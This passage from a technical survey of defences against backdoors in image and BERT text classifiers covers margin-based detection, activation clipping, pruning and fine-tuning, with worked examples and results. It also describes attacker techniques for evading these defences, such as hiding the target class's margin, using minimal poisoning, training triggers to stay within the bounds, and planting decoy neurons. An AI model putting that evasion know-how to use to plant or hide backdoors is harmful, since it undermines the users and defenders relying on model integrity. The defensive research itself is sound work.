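5. If p is below 0.05, report a backdoor and name the class with margin r_max as its target.

The exponent is needed because the largest of several ordinary margins will look large. With ten classes, an r_max at the 99th percentile of the fitted curve gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.086, which is too high to count as a detection. At the 99.9th percentile, p is about 0.009.

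The search maximises the margin, not just the logit, because some classes resemble each other. On Tiny ImageNet, an input that maximises the "plunger" logit also gets a high "drumstick" logit, so its margin is small. If many classes have a similar class like this, a class without one looks like an outlier even in a clean model.

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 with five triggers, applying each to one source class in some models and to all source classes in others. Across these ten combinations, the share of models in which MM-BD found the backdoor and identified its target ranged from 76.7% to 100%. It took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger for every class. Wang and colleagues also trained five models on poisoned data with DP-SGD, and MM-BD detected all five.

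False alarms are more common when there are few classes, because there are fewer margins to fit the curve to. CIFAR-10 leaves only nine. At the 0.05 threshold, MM-BD caught 91.3% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models but also flagged 11.3% of clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced detection to 82.3%. Severe class imbalance can also trigger a false alarm. If every class is the backdoor target of some other class, there are no ordinary margins for comparison, and the defender has to set the threshold another way.

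An attacker who controls training can evade the detector by adding the target class's maximum margin to the training loss. In the strongest version, the attacker also increases the margins of the other classes. That model had an attack success rate of 96.04% and clean accuracy of 88.75%, and its p-value of 0.34 was far too high to count as a detection. One epoch of the attack took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all 60 epochs of ordinary training.

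Attackers can also evade MM-BD with less effort, by poisoning less data. The CIFAR-10 attacks in the 2022 tests used 500 to 2,000 poisoned images. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) used roughly the fewest that still gave a high success rate, which was 50 for *BadNets*. MM-BD then detected 82% of *BadNets* backdoors that worked on all classes and 66% of those that worked on a single source class. When the attacker also put the trigger on correctly labelled images of the remaining classes, detection fell to 40%. MM-BD detected none of the single-source WaNet backdoors.

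The remedy uses ten clean images per class to identify the features that normally define a class, and penalises the search for using them. The search then has few features left for building a margin for an ordinary class, but it can still use the trigger for the target class. Detection of single-source BadNets backdoors rose from 66% to 96%, and the share of clean models correctly passed rose from 86% to 96%. Detection reached only 20% for single-source WaNet, so a pass from either version is weak evidence that a model is clean.

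### How a bound undoes a trigger, and what else it changes

A defender who finds a backdoor, or cannot rule one out, can limit the activations that carry it. In a hypothetical network with two classes and two activations, *a* and *b*, the source logit is 2*a* and the target logit is *b*. The defender clips *b* at 5 and leaves *a* unchanged, so the target logit cannot exceed 5.

| Image | a | b | Logits before (source, target) | Label before | Logits after (source, target) | Label after |
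|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source image | 4 | 1 | 8, 1 | Source | 8, 1 | Source |
| The same image with the trigger | 4 | 20 | 8, 20 | Target | 8, 5 | Source |
| Clean target image | 3 | 7 | 6, 7 | Target | 6, 5 | Source (wrong) |

The trigger raises b from 1 to 20 and flips the label. Clipping b at 5 restores the label, because the evidence for the source class is still there and exceeds 5. But clipping also reduces accuracy, because it lowers b from 7 to 5 on the clean target image, which the model had classified correctly by a narrow margin and now gets wrong.

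In this case the defender could have avoided the loss in accuracy, since any bound between 6 and 8 classifies all three images correctly. With a weaker source image, no bound works. If a is 3, the source logit is 6, so the bound on b must be below 6 to restore the label when the trigger is present, but above 6 to classify the clean target image correctly. Careful tuning therefore cannot always prevent the loss.

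### MM-BM: the smallest bounds that preserve accuracy

*MM-BD* also introduced a repair, MM-BM, or maximum-margin backdoor mitigation. It looks for the smallest bounds that keep accuracy on a set of clean images at or above a floor, set at 95%. To do this, it minimises

average squared change in the clean images' logits + λ × Σ ‖z_l‖₂

where z_l is the list of bounds in layer l and ‖z_l‖₂ is its l2 size. The weight λ increases when accuracy is above the floor and decreases when it is below. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues applied bounds to three convolutional layers.

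With 20 clean images per class, MM-BM reduced attack success to between 1.8% and 12.2% for four of the five triggers. Attack success stayed above 99% for the fifth, a faint chessboard pattern that covers the whole image.

The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) criticises the penalty for adding up bounds from different layers without adjusting for the scale of their activations. A layer with typical activations around 10 therefore counts for more than one with activations around 0.1. The survey also objects that the original experiments did not report recovered accuracy, so a repaired model might have sent triggered images to other wrong classes. The same group later measured recovered accuracy.

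### MMAC: bounds that limit the margin

Maximum-margin activation clipping (MMAC) penalises the margin directly, because a large margin is the evidence of a backdoor, whereas MM-BM penalises large bounds. MMAC gives each neuron in a fully connected layer its own bound, but all the neurons in a convolutional channel share one. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 neurons therefore needs 64 bounds for its 65,536 activations.

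Wang and colleagues choose the bounds by minimising a loss with two terms, here called fidelity and margin:

loss = fidelity + λ × margin

fidelity = average over x in D and c in Y of [f̄_c(x; Z) − f_c(x)]²

margin = average over c in Y and j from 1 to J_c of the maximum over x_jc in X of [f̄_c(x_jc; Z) − max over k ≠ c of f̄_k(x_jc; Z)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the set of clean images, and Y is the set of classes.
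- Z is the full set of bounds, the only thing that the method changes in the network.
- f_c(x) is the original network's logit for class c on image x, and f̄_c(x; Z) is the clipped network's logit.
- X is the set of all possible images, with pixel values between 0 and 1.
- J_c is the number of searches for a large margin in class c, and x_jc is the image that search j looks for.
- λ is a positive number that sets how much the margin term counts.

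The fidelity term keeps the clipped network's logits close to the original ones on clean images. The original logits can serve as targets on the assumption that the backdoor has little effect on them. On CIFAR-10, each clean image then provides ten target numbers instead of one label, which helps when images are scarce. The margin term covers every class, so the defender does not need to know which one the attacker chose.

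The method uses 50 clean images and 50 searches per class. It needs several searches because gradient ascent finds different local peaks from different starting points, and large margins elsewhere in the input space may matter as well as the highest one.

The optimisation alternates between images and bounds. Gradient ascent finds the images with the largest margins under the current bounds, then gradient descent adjusts the bounds to reduce the loss while those images stay fixed. The steps repeat because new bounds can change which images have the largest margins. The process stops when the loss changes by less than 0.0001 between rounds, or after 300 rounds.

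The invented network shows how the two terms balance. Let D consist of its two clean images, and suppose that a can reach at most 10, b can reach at least 20, and b has a bound u between 1 and 7. The only logit that clipping changes in D is the target image's 7, so fidelity is (7 − u)² / 4. The largest possible margins are 20 for the source class and u for the target class, so the margin term is (20 + u) / 2. The loss is smallest at

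u = 7 − λ

With λ = 2, the bound is 5, which stops the trigger but makes the model misclassify the clean target image. With λ = 0.5, the bound is 6.5, and the model labels all three images in the table correctly.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues adjust λ automatically in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023), using the same kind of accuracy floor as MM-BM. In the example, λ = 2 leaves only half of D correctly labelled, so the algorithm would reduce λ. Because of its repeated searches, MMAC took about 274 seconds per model, compared with 25 for MM-BM.

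The Taylor approximation also gives a reason to expect clipping to work. With bars for the clipped network, g_t and g_s for the target and source logits, and a misprinted sign corrected, the bound in Wang and colleagues' appendix is approximately

D̄(x + δ) ≤ D̄(x) + ‖δ‖ × ‖∇ḡ_t(x)‖ − δ · ∇ḡ_s(x)

A neuron above its bound has a gradient of zero, so increasing its input further does not change the logits. If clipping makes the gradient of the target logit small enough on source images, the right-hand side is negative and the trigger fails. Clipping is not guaranteed to make the gradient that small, and the approximation becomes unreliable for large triggers.

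### MMDF: comparing the original and clipped networks

The maximum-margin defence framework, MMDF, keeps both networks and runs each test image through them. Let c* be the label from the original network. MMDF calculates

S = (margin of c* in the original network) − (margin of c* in the clipped network)

Clipping should reduce the margin much more on a triggered image than on a clean one. MMDF fits a normal distribution to the values of S on the clean images and flags a test image if, under that distribution, the probability of a value at least as large as the image's S is below 0.005. An unflagged image keeps its original label. For a flagged image, the defender can refuse to give a label or use the clipped network's highest-scoring class other than c*.

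This can recover the clean target image that clipping at 5 misclassified. Clipping lowers that image's margin from 1 to −1, so S is 2, and lowers the triggered image's margin from 12 to −3, so S is 15. If S has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on clean images, the cutoff is about 2.6. MMDF therefore flags the triggered image and labels it "source", but keeps the clean image's original label, which is correct. It also correctly classifies the weaker source image when the trigger is present, because S is again 15. No single bound could do this and also classify the clean target image correctly.

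Wang and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, which also counts any disagreement between the two networks' labels as a detection. Under that rule, a clean image that MMAC mislabels would stay mislabelled, so MMDF could hardly be more accurate than MMAC on clean images. But the published results show higher clean accuracy for MMDF, which fits the rule based on S alone.

### Results on CIFAR-10

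The table compares the three methods on a ResNet-32, each with 50 clean images per class. Each cell shows the percentages for attack success, recovered accuracy and clean accuracy, in that order. The blended trigger here is a 3 × 3 patch mixed faintly into the image, not a picture spread across all of it. The clean-label attack is the one called CL in the decoy-shortcut results.

| Attack | No defence | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
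|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.26 / 0.59 / 91.26 | 81.77 / 14.19 / 88.48 | 26.19 / 52.12 / 87.92 | 0.45 / 67.35 / 89.12 |
| *BadNets* | 99.41 / 0.57 / 91.63 | 1.49 / 86.53 / 89.12 | 2.21 / 83.57 / 88.42 | 0.09 / 86.01 / 89.42 |
| Blended patch | 95.08 / 4.67 / 91.57 | 3.45 / 86.92 / 88.67 | 4.00 / 85.18 / 88.23 | 1.24 / 86.92 / 90.04 |
| WaNet | 96.25 / 3.48 / 90.94 | 9.85 / 78.23 / 86.24 | 4.24 / 84.20 / 88.00 | 2.66 / 85.02 / 87.02 |
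| Input-aware | 94.26 / 5.50 / 90.65 | 1.57 / 79.75 / 86.08 | 1.70 / 81.86 / 88.98 | 3.37 / 80.81 / 89.22 |
| Clean-label | 94.13 / 5.72 / 88.68 | 1.79 / 85.79 / 86.16 | 1.74 / 85.76 / 86.21 | 0.01 / 86.81 / 86.79 |
| No attack (clean accuracy only) | 91.41 | 88.70 | 87.47 | 88.99 |

Both 2023 papers report these results, but Wang and colleagues say the main experiments used a ResNet-18. The same table includes four repairs based on pruning or fine-tuning. The best of them reduced attack success much more than MMAC on the chessboard trigger, much less on the clean-label attack, and about as much on the other four attacks.

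Against five of the six attacks, MMAC reduced attack success to below 5% and returned most triggered images to their true class. MM-BM did about as well on four of those five, and slightly better on three. The evidence for limiting margins instead of bounds therefore comes from WaNet and the chessboard trigger, and MMAC reduced accuracy more than MM-BM when there was no attack.

The chessboard trigger raises alternate pixels by 3/255. This changes many activations slightly rather than a few greatly, so most stay within the range that clean images produce. A bound low enough to block them would also clip activations from clean images. MMAC reduced the trigger's average success rate to 26.19%, but the standard deviation across models was 36.49 points, so the repair worked far better on some models than on others.

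MMDF reduced the chessboard attack's success rate to 0.45%, probably because S can reflect the combined effect of many small changes on the margin. However, it recovered the correct label for only 67.35% of the triggered images and assigned almost a third to a wrong class other than the attacker's target. MMDF can detect a suspect label, but it still relies on the clipped network to replace it.

A defender usually doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, so the no-attack row shows how much accuracy is lost by applying each method as a precaution. Compared with the same models before clipping, MM-BM lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, MMAC by 3.9 and MMDF by 2.4. On these figures, MMDF is the best of the three if the defender can run two networks for every prediction.

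Wang and colleagues also ran smaller tests on other datasets, using only five clean images per class. With no attack, MMAC lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points on Tiny ImageNet, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 4.8 on the GTSRB traffic signs. The chessboard trigger remained the hardest to stop, and on GTSRB it succeeded 17.95% of the time even against MMDF.

The method also works with activation functions that have no lower limit, as long as the defender adds lower bounds. In a ResNet-18 that used LeakyReLU, which lets through a fraction of each negative value, MMAC reduced the success rate of *BadNets* from 99.98% to 4.77%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.96% to 87.16%.

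Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who controls the training and has the defender's clean images. The attacker repeatedly estimates the bounds and retrains the network so the trigger works within them. The strongest version succeeded 53.08% of the time against MMAC but only 2.28% against MMDF. It also reduced the undefended model's clean accuracy to 77.77%, low enough to make a buyer suspicious. The test used only the *BadNets* trigger, and it is less informative about MMDF than about MMAC because the attacker's loss did not include S.

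### Why clipping can raise accuracy on an imbalanced model

Class imbalance can also cause excessive margins. A network trained on many cars and few trucks tends to label trucks as cars, and training for too long can make this worse. MMAC cannot correct this kind of error because it preserves the original logits, including their bias. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 73.36% to 72.63%. Wang and colleagues adapted MMAC into maximum-margin overfitting mitigation (MMOM), which keeps the margin term but replaces the fidelity term with the cross-entropy loss on the clean images' true labels.

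The same bound can help in the invented network. Suppose "target" is a common class, "source" is a rare one, and an image of the rare class has a = 3 and b = 7. The original network wrongly chooses the common class by 7 to 6, and clipping b at 5 corrects the label. Clipping would also make the network mislabel an image of the common class with the same activations, but if the network chooses common classes too often, clipping can correct more labels than it makes wrong.

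The experiments used imbalanced training sets and balanced test sets. "Long-tailed" means that class sizes shrink gradually, and "step" means that half the classes are common and half are rare. The ratio compares the sizes of the largest and smallest classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after MMOM | CIFAR-100 before | CIFAR-100 after MMOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed, 100 to 1 | 73.36% | 80.98% | 40.91% | 41.42% |
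| Long-tailed, 10 to 1 | 87.80% | 88.43% | 59.16% | 59.60% |
| Step, 100 to 1 | 67.86% | 77.37% | 39.18% | 37.08% |
| Step, 10 to 1 | 86.12% | 88.21% | 53.08% | 54.46% |

Overall accuracy rose most on CIFAR-10 with severe imbalance, where rare classes improved a lot and common ones got slightly worse. It fell only on CIFAR-100, where the rare classes had just five training images each. The network had hardly learned to recognise them, and clipping cannot add missing features. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 200 on the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set made the two rarest classes less accurate, and applying MMOM to that network raised its overall accuracy from 75.14% to 82.84%.

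Most of this improvement comes from fitting the bounds to balanced, labelled data rather than from limiting margins. With λ = 0, which removes the margin term, accuracy on the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set was already 80.09%. The best of the other settings reached 80.80%, and the largest λ reduced accuracy to 72.50%. The comparison methods all acted during training, so the results do not show whether clipping uses 500 balanced images better than fine-tuning does.

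On a model trained normally on balanced CIFAR-10, where there was nothing to correct, MMOM lowered accuracy only from 93.20% to 93.08%. Wang and colleagues suggest running MMOM and MMDF in parallel when the defender doesn't know whether a model's overfitting is malicious, but they did not test the combination.

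## Setting the clipping bounds, and where clipping fails

Clipping activations requires deciding how tight to make the bounds, whether to add lower bounds, which layers to clip, and which clean data to fit the bounds on. Poor choices reduce accuracy or leave the backdoor working. Some triggers, such as the chessboard pattern, can get past even carefully fitted bounds.

### How tight to make the bounds

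The simplest rule sets every neuron's bound the same number of standard deviations above its average activation on clean images. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with the DFST backdoor, whose trigger makes a picture look sunlit. With bounds at 3.5 standard deviations, clean accuracy was about 90%, but the attack still succeeded about 20% of the time. Lowering the bounds to 1.5 standard deviations reduced attack success to about 4%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to about 40%. Using the same number for every neuron works badly because some neurons matter mainly to the backdoor and others mainly to ordinary recognition.

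UNIT therefore fits a separate bound for each neuron:

1. Split the clean images four to one into a fitting set and a validation set.
2. Start each bound at the neuron's mean activation on the fitting set plus four standard deviations.
3. Adjust the bounds by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy loss on the fitting set plus α times the sum of the bounds.
4. After each step, measure accuracy on the validation set. If it has dropped by more than an allowance, normally 2 percentage points, halve α. Otherwise double it.
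5. After 50 steps, keep the tightest bounds that stayed within the allowance.

On the DFST model, these bounds gave 91.6% clean accuracy and 4.0% attack success. Cheng and colleagues tested 14 attacks on a ResNet-18, using 2,500 clean images, or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Average attack success fell from 98.39% to 3.20%, and average clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%. Fitting took about 20 seconds. Accuracy fell by 2.83 points on an unpoisoned ResNet-18 and by 0.3 to 2.0 points on five other combinations of dataset and network.

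The allowance is the main setting the defender must choose. The table shows its effect on a model with the Trojan backdoor. Before clipping, the model had 94.73% clean accuracy and the attack success rate was 100%.

| Allowed drop in validation accuracy | Clean accuracy on test images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 94.08% | 4.01% |
| 0.1 points | 93.89% | 3.56% |
| 2 points | 92.38% | 2.17% |
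| 5 points | 88.36% | 1.40% |
| 10 points | 84.21% | 1.12% |

Most of the benefit came from the loosest bounds. Raising the allowed accuracy loss from 2 points to 10 reduced accuracy by another 8.2 points but attack success by only 1.05 points. However, the Trojan attack is an easy case for clipping because its trigger is designed to drive chosen neurons to high values. Tighter bounds might help more against a trigger with weaker effects.

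Small differences in the table mean little. With 2,500 clean images, the validation set has 500, so one image changes validation accuracy by 0.2 points. Allowances of 0.01 and 0.1 points therefore both mean that validation accuracy may not fall at all, and the differences between those two rows must have another cause, such as chance. Test accuracy still fell by 0.65 points or more under that rule, so a defender should measure the loss of accuracy on images that were not used to choose the bounds.

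### Whether to add lower bounds

A ReLU activation is never negative, so an upper bound is enough to confine it. In transformers, the activations passed between blocks of layers can be negative, and a trigger can push them down as well as up. If a neuron's activation stays between −2 and 2 on clean text and a trigger sends it to −9, an upper bound won't clip it.

Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, put bounds on both sides of these activations in text classifiers built on BERT, a transformer with 110 million weights. The clipped activation is

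max(min(activation, upper bound), lower bound)

The method starts with intervals wide enough to clip nothing, then narrows them by minimising

average squared change in the clean texts' logits + λ × Σ ‖upper bounds − lower bounds‖₂

where the sum runs over the transformer's blocks. Accuracy on a clean validation set must stay above a floor, for example no more than 3% below its original value. This is the MM-BM loss with the width of the interval in place of the height of the bound.

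BadActs also reduces the loss of accuracy by clipping activations only for suspicious texts. A detector flags a text when too few of its neuron activations fall within three standard deviations of their clean averages, with the threshold set to flag 20% of clean validation texts. Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, this selective clipping gave 93.10% clean accuracy, 73.71% recovered accuracy and 23.90% attack success. Clipping activations for every text lowered attack success slightly, to 22.31%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 90.71%.

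Attack success averaged about 10% when the trigger was a rare word and about 35% when it was a biblical writing style or a particular sentence structure. The backdoor doesn't cause all of these errors. On a two-class hate-speech dataset where BadActs left attack success at 47.30%, even an unpoisoned model mislabeled about 34% of texts rewritten in the biblical style.

The evidence that image classifiers need lower bounds is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that a *BadNets* trigger produced unusually large activations, both negative and positive, in the LeakyReLU network they clipped on both sides. But UNIT, which uses only upper bounds, reduced the success rate of *BadNets* to 0.96% in another LeakyReLU network, while clean accuracy fell from 94.17% to 92.02%. The upper bounds may have been enough because LeakyReLU shrinks negative values, typically by a factor of ten or more. UNIT also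 reduced the success rate of *BadNets* from 100% to 5.78% in an image transformer, where clean accuracy fell by 3.23 percentage points.

UNIT worked less well with the sigmoid and tanh functions, leaving attack success at 5.31% and 6.03%. Both functions already cap activations at 1, which probably makes the gap between clean and triggered values smaller.

### Which layers to clip

MM-BM clips three convolutional layers near the input, and Wang and colleagues say they chose these layers arbitrarily. Clipping there may easily block a simple patch, but a network can detect a more complex trigger in later layers. Cheng and colleagues compared clipping all layers of a ResNet-18 with clipping only the first two or the last two. They also tried setting any activation above its bound to zero in every layer. The table shows attack success after each repair.

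| Trigger | All layers clipped | First two clipped | Last two clipped | All layers, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 0.78% | 3.19% | 1.42% | 1.97% |
| Trojan | 2.17% | 5.29% | 2.48% | 4.67% |
| Reflection of another picture | 6.63% | 74.80% | 7.95% | 23.89% |
| Photo filter | 4.98% | 78.40% | 7.17% | 12.03% |
| DFST | 4.02% | 76.58% | 34.76% | 8.62% |
| Adap-Blend | 15.03% | 78.69% | 57.76% | 39.93% |
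| Average | 5.60% | 52.83% | 18.59% | 15.19% |

Adap-Blend comes from an attack that trains the network to keep clean and triggered activations close together. Clipping all layers worked best against every trigger. Average clean accuracy was 91.7% with all layers clipped, compared with 92.0% when only the first two were clipped and 90.8% when only the last two were.

Setting high activations to zero was less effective than clipping them and gave a lower accuracy of 90.9%. A neuron can respond to both the trigger and a real feature of the image. Clipping removes only the part of the activation above the bound, so the real feature can still contribute to the label.

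### Where the clean data comes from

Fewer clean images make the bounds less reliable. When the number of images fell from 2,500 to 500, UNIT's average attack success over the 14 attacks rose from 3.20% to 5.88%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.77% to 89.41%. With only 50 images, attack success averaged 8.41% and clean accuracy was 87.57%. In the worst case, Adap-Blend, attack success rose from 15.03% with 2,500 images to 58.57% with 50. With 50 images, the validation set has only ten, so each image accounts for 10 percentage points of measured accuracy, which is too coarse to measure an allowance of 2 points.

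A defender who has the poisoned training set but no trusted images can try to pick clean images from it. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, do this in three steps:

1. For every training image, average the usual cross-entropy loss with a version that swaps the label and the prediction. Keep the images with the lowest result in each class, 2,500 in total.
2. Fit upper bounds on these images with the same kind of loss as MM-BM.
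3. Retrain only the last layer of the clipped network on them. The loss rewards correct labels and also similar predictions for an image and an altered copy, such as a mirrored one.

PAD-FT's first step selects the images with the lowest loss as clean, whereas ABL treats such images as poisoned. ABL measures the loss early in training, when poisoned images stand out, while PAD-FT measures it on a finished network, which has usually learned most clean images well too. Poisoned images can still be selected. In a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, they all carry the target label, so they can make up at most 250 of the 2,500 selected images. Keeping the poisoned images' logits unchanged would loosen the bounds that are supposed to stop the trigger.

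The table gives results with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Each pair shows attack success and then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | MM-BM | PAD-FT, clipping only | PAD-FT, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 93.79 / 91.82 | 28.07 / 87.33 | 28.13 / 83.28 | 6.62 / 85.34 |
| Blended | 99.76 / 93.69 | 29.11 / 84.57 | 28.47 / 82.97 | 6.56 / 83.40 |
| WaNet | 96.93 / 90.57 | 20.20 / 84.38 | 20.18 / 84.84 | 8.92 / 86.86 |

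Clipping with the selected images stopped the attacks about as well as MM-BM, which normally uses trusted images, although accuracy was 4 points lower for *BadNets*. Neither method worked well until PAD-FT retrained the last layer. *BadNets* succeeded 28.07% of the time against MM-BM, much more than the 1.49% originally reported on a different network. The rate was 11.33% when 5% of the data was poisoned, so the amount of poisoned data may explain part of the gap.

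Retraining was less useful on CIFAR-100, where 2,500 images are only 25 per class. With 10% poisoning, clipping alone reduced attack success to below 1%, and retraining lowered clean accuracy by a further 5 to 12 points. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that selecting more images helped at first but eventually reduced accuracy and raised attack success. They suggest this happened because more poisoned images were entering the set.

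Bounds fitted on trusted images can still reduce accuracy if those images differ from those the classifier processes in use. For example, bounds fitted on daytime photographs might clip the large activations that headlights produce at night. Accuracy would then look normal on the defender's images but fall in deployment. The experiments with UNIT, BadActs and PAD-FT took their clean data from the same datasets as their test data, so their accuracy figures do not include this loss. To check for this problem, defenders can compare how often activations reach their bounds on the fitting images and on recent inputs. If activations from many ordinary inputs reach them more often, the bounds probably need refitting on more representative data.

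### Triggers that stay within the normal range

Each bound limits a single neuron, so clipping can fail to stop a trigger that produces an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose the source logit is 8 and the target logit is the sum of four neurons. Each neuron can reach 3 on ordinary images of the target class, but all four rarely do so at once. A trigger that raises all four to 3 gives the target class a logit of 12, so the network predicts that class, and bounds of 3 have no effect because no neuron exceeds them. If the trigger instead raised one neuron to 12 and left the others at 0, the same bounds would reduce the target logit to 3 and restore the correct label.

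If the four bounds were equal, they would have to be below 2 to stop the spread-out trigger. But bounds that low would make the network mislabel an ordinary target image with activations of 3, 3, 0 and 0 and a source logit of 5. Without clipping, its target logit is 6, so the network labels it correctly. With bounds just below 2, the target logit falls below 4, which is less than the source logit. Bounds that are too tight can be detected because they lower clean accuracy, but neither clean accuracy nor a test with a simple patch would reveal bounds that fail to stop a spread-out trigger.

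Wang and colleagues think this is probably why MM-BM failed against the chessboard trigger. As evidence, they fitted a second set of bounds on triggered images with the target label, to see how large the activations had to be for the backdoor to work. Some of these bounds were well above those fitted on clean images for *BadNets*, but the two sets were much closer for the chessboard. The later MMAC paper also found that the chessboard raised channels' largest activations only slightly above clean levels.

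These measurements support the first part of the explanation, that individual activations stay close to normal, but they don't test whether many small changes together cause the wrong label. A more direct test would be to reset groups of neurons to their clean values and check when the correct label returns. The choice of layers may also have contributed to the chessboard result, because MM-BM clipped only three, and UNIT's results show how much this choice can matter for complex triggers. The trigger's spread over many neurons is therefore a plausible explanation, but no source here confirms it.

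UNIT has a similar weakness despite clipping every layer. It only reduced attack success from 95.48% to 37.97% for Narcissus and from 88.74% to 48.58% for COMBAT, another clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by about 4 points in both cases. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these triggers change the distribution of activations too subtly for the bounds to separate them, but did not test this explanation either.

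### Attackers who keep activations ordinary

An attacker who controls training can penalise differences between the activations of clean and triggered images. Cheng and colleagues tried this with a *BadNets* trigger at several strengths. The strongest penalty reduced the measured difference from 0.1108 to 0.0015 and lowered the undefended model's clean accuracy by 1.4 points. UNIT still limited attack success to at most 1.07% at every strength.

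A similar attack on a film-review dataset moderately weakened BadActs, reducing recovered accuracy from 81.14% to 75.00% for rare-word triggers and from 57.24% to 43.64% for sentence-structure triggers. Yi and colleagues found that the attack brought triggered texts much closer to clean ones overall but left certain neurons far outside their normal range. Clipping removes these large deviations, even when the average difference is small.

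An attacker can also target the defender's bounds directly by training the backdoor to work within them, as in the adaptive attack on MMAC. Cheng and colleagues did not try this against UNIT, so their result is little evidence of how well UNIT would resist it. But hiding the large margin is not enough to defeat clipping. When Wang and colleagues trained backdoored models to evade MM-BD, MM-BM still lowered average attack success to 2.3%, with clean accuracy of 85.8%.

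### Alternatives that use the same signal

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) removes channels whose output can change too much when their input changes slightly. It measures this sensitivity by each channel's Lipschitz constant. For a single ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1, the constant is the length of the weight vector, √5 or about 2.2. Multiplying the weights by 20, as Gu and colleagues did to strengthen a backdoor, also multiplies the constant by 20. CLP calculates an upper bound on the constant from the weights and removes channels where this bound is unusually high, so it needs no clean images.

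Cheng and colleagues compared CLP with UNIT on the same models. Both reduced *BadNets* to about 1% attack success (1.18% with CLP and 0.78% with UNIT). CLP was much weaker than UNIT against the photo filter (48.08% against 4.98%), the reflection (36.16% against 6.63%) and Narcissus (84.64% against 37.97%). Clean accuracy differed by no more than a point. CLP is therefore most useful to a defender who has no images. Removing a channel, as CLP does, also loses any real features the channel detects, which clipping avoids.

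Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) looks at the direction in which activations move. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, start from the observation that a trigger moves an image's activations roughly towards those of the target class. They calculate a typical activation vector, or prototype, for each class from clean images. For an image of class c with activations f(x), the method then penalises

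cosine of the angle between (f(x) − P_c) and (P_t − P_c)

where P_c is the prototype of the image's own class and P_t is that of the target. This is the paper's gradient formula written out for the activations. If P_c is (0, 0) and P_t is (4, 0), an image at (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 and a large penalty, whereas one at (−1, 3) has a cosine of −0.32. PGBD adds ten times this penalty to the usual classification loss and fine-tunes the network for 35 epochs. It infers the target class with Neural Cleanse, and a variant treats each class as the target in turn.

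The penalty depends on all the activations in a layer together, so in principle it can respond to a change spread over many neurons. But fine-tuning uses only clean images, so it can only discourage a direction the trigger is expected to share. The published tests did not include the chessboard trigger, so they do not show whether PGBD solves the problem that MM-BM failed to solve.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, PGBD reduced BadNets' attack success rate from 88.93% to 0.82%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. It reduced Blended's from 92.94% to 4.87%, but accuracy fell by 7.0 points. PGBD also worked against everyday objects used as triggers. In a face-recognition test with sunglasses as the trigger, attack success fell from 86.19% to 4.97%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.33% to 71.67%. Against the WaNet version of an attack designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside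 the network, PGBD reduced attack success from 93.15% to 0.40%, but accuracy fell from 85.17% to 74.55%.

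## Removing a backdoor by pruning, fine-tuning or unlearning

Pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning change the network's weights, unlike clipping. Pruning deletes neurons, fine-tuning trains the network further on clean images, and unlearning trains it to ignore a reconstructed trigger. Fine-tuning requires almost no assumptions about the backdoor, while methods that search for the trigger require more and can miss a trigger of an unexpected kind.

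### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

Fine-tuning continues training on trusted images with correct labels. It can fail because it may not change the weights responsible for the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean image also has zero gradient, so its weights don't change. In a backdoored speech recogniser, fine-tuning reduced attack success only from 77% to 43.5%.

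How well fine-tuning removes backdoors varies widely between studies. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, fine-tuned four models containing *BadNets* backdoors for one epoch, and attack success stayed above 93% in all of them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, reduced the success of *BadNets* on CIFAR-10 to 1.90% by fine-tuning on 5% of the training data. The studies used different networks and training settings, so neither figure reliably predicts how well fine-tuning will work elsewhere.

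Fine-pruning deletes the inactive neurons before fine-tuning the rest:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete channels one at a time, starting with the lowest average.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network.

On the speech recogniser, pruning alone reduced attack success to 13%. The full procedure reduced it to 2.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 98.8%.

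An attacker can evade pruning by training a clean network, removing its inactive neurons, training the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then putting the inactive neurons back as decoys. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a face recogniser, pruning did not stop the attack until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. But this attack makes the backdoor share neurons with ordinary recognition, so fine-tuning can change their weights. Fine-pruning reduced the attack's success to zero with almost no loss of accuracy.

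### Pruning fragile neurons, and distillation

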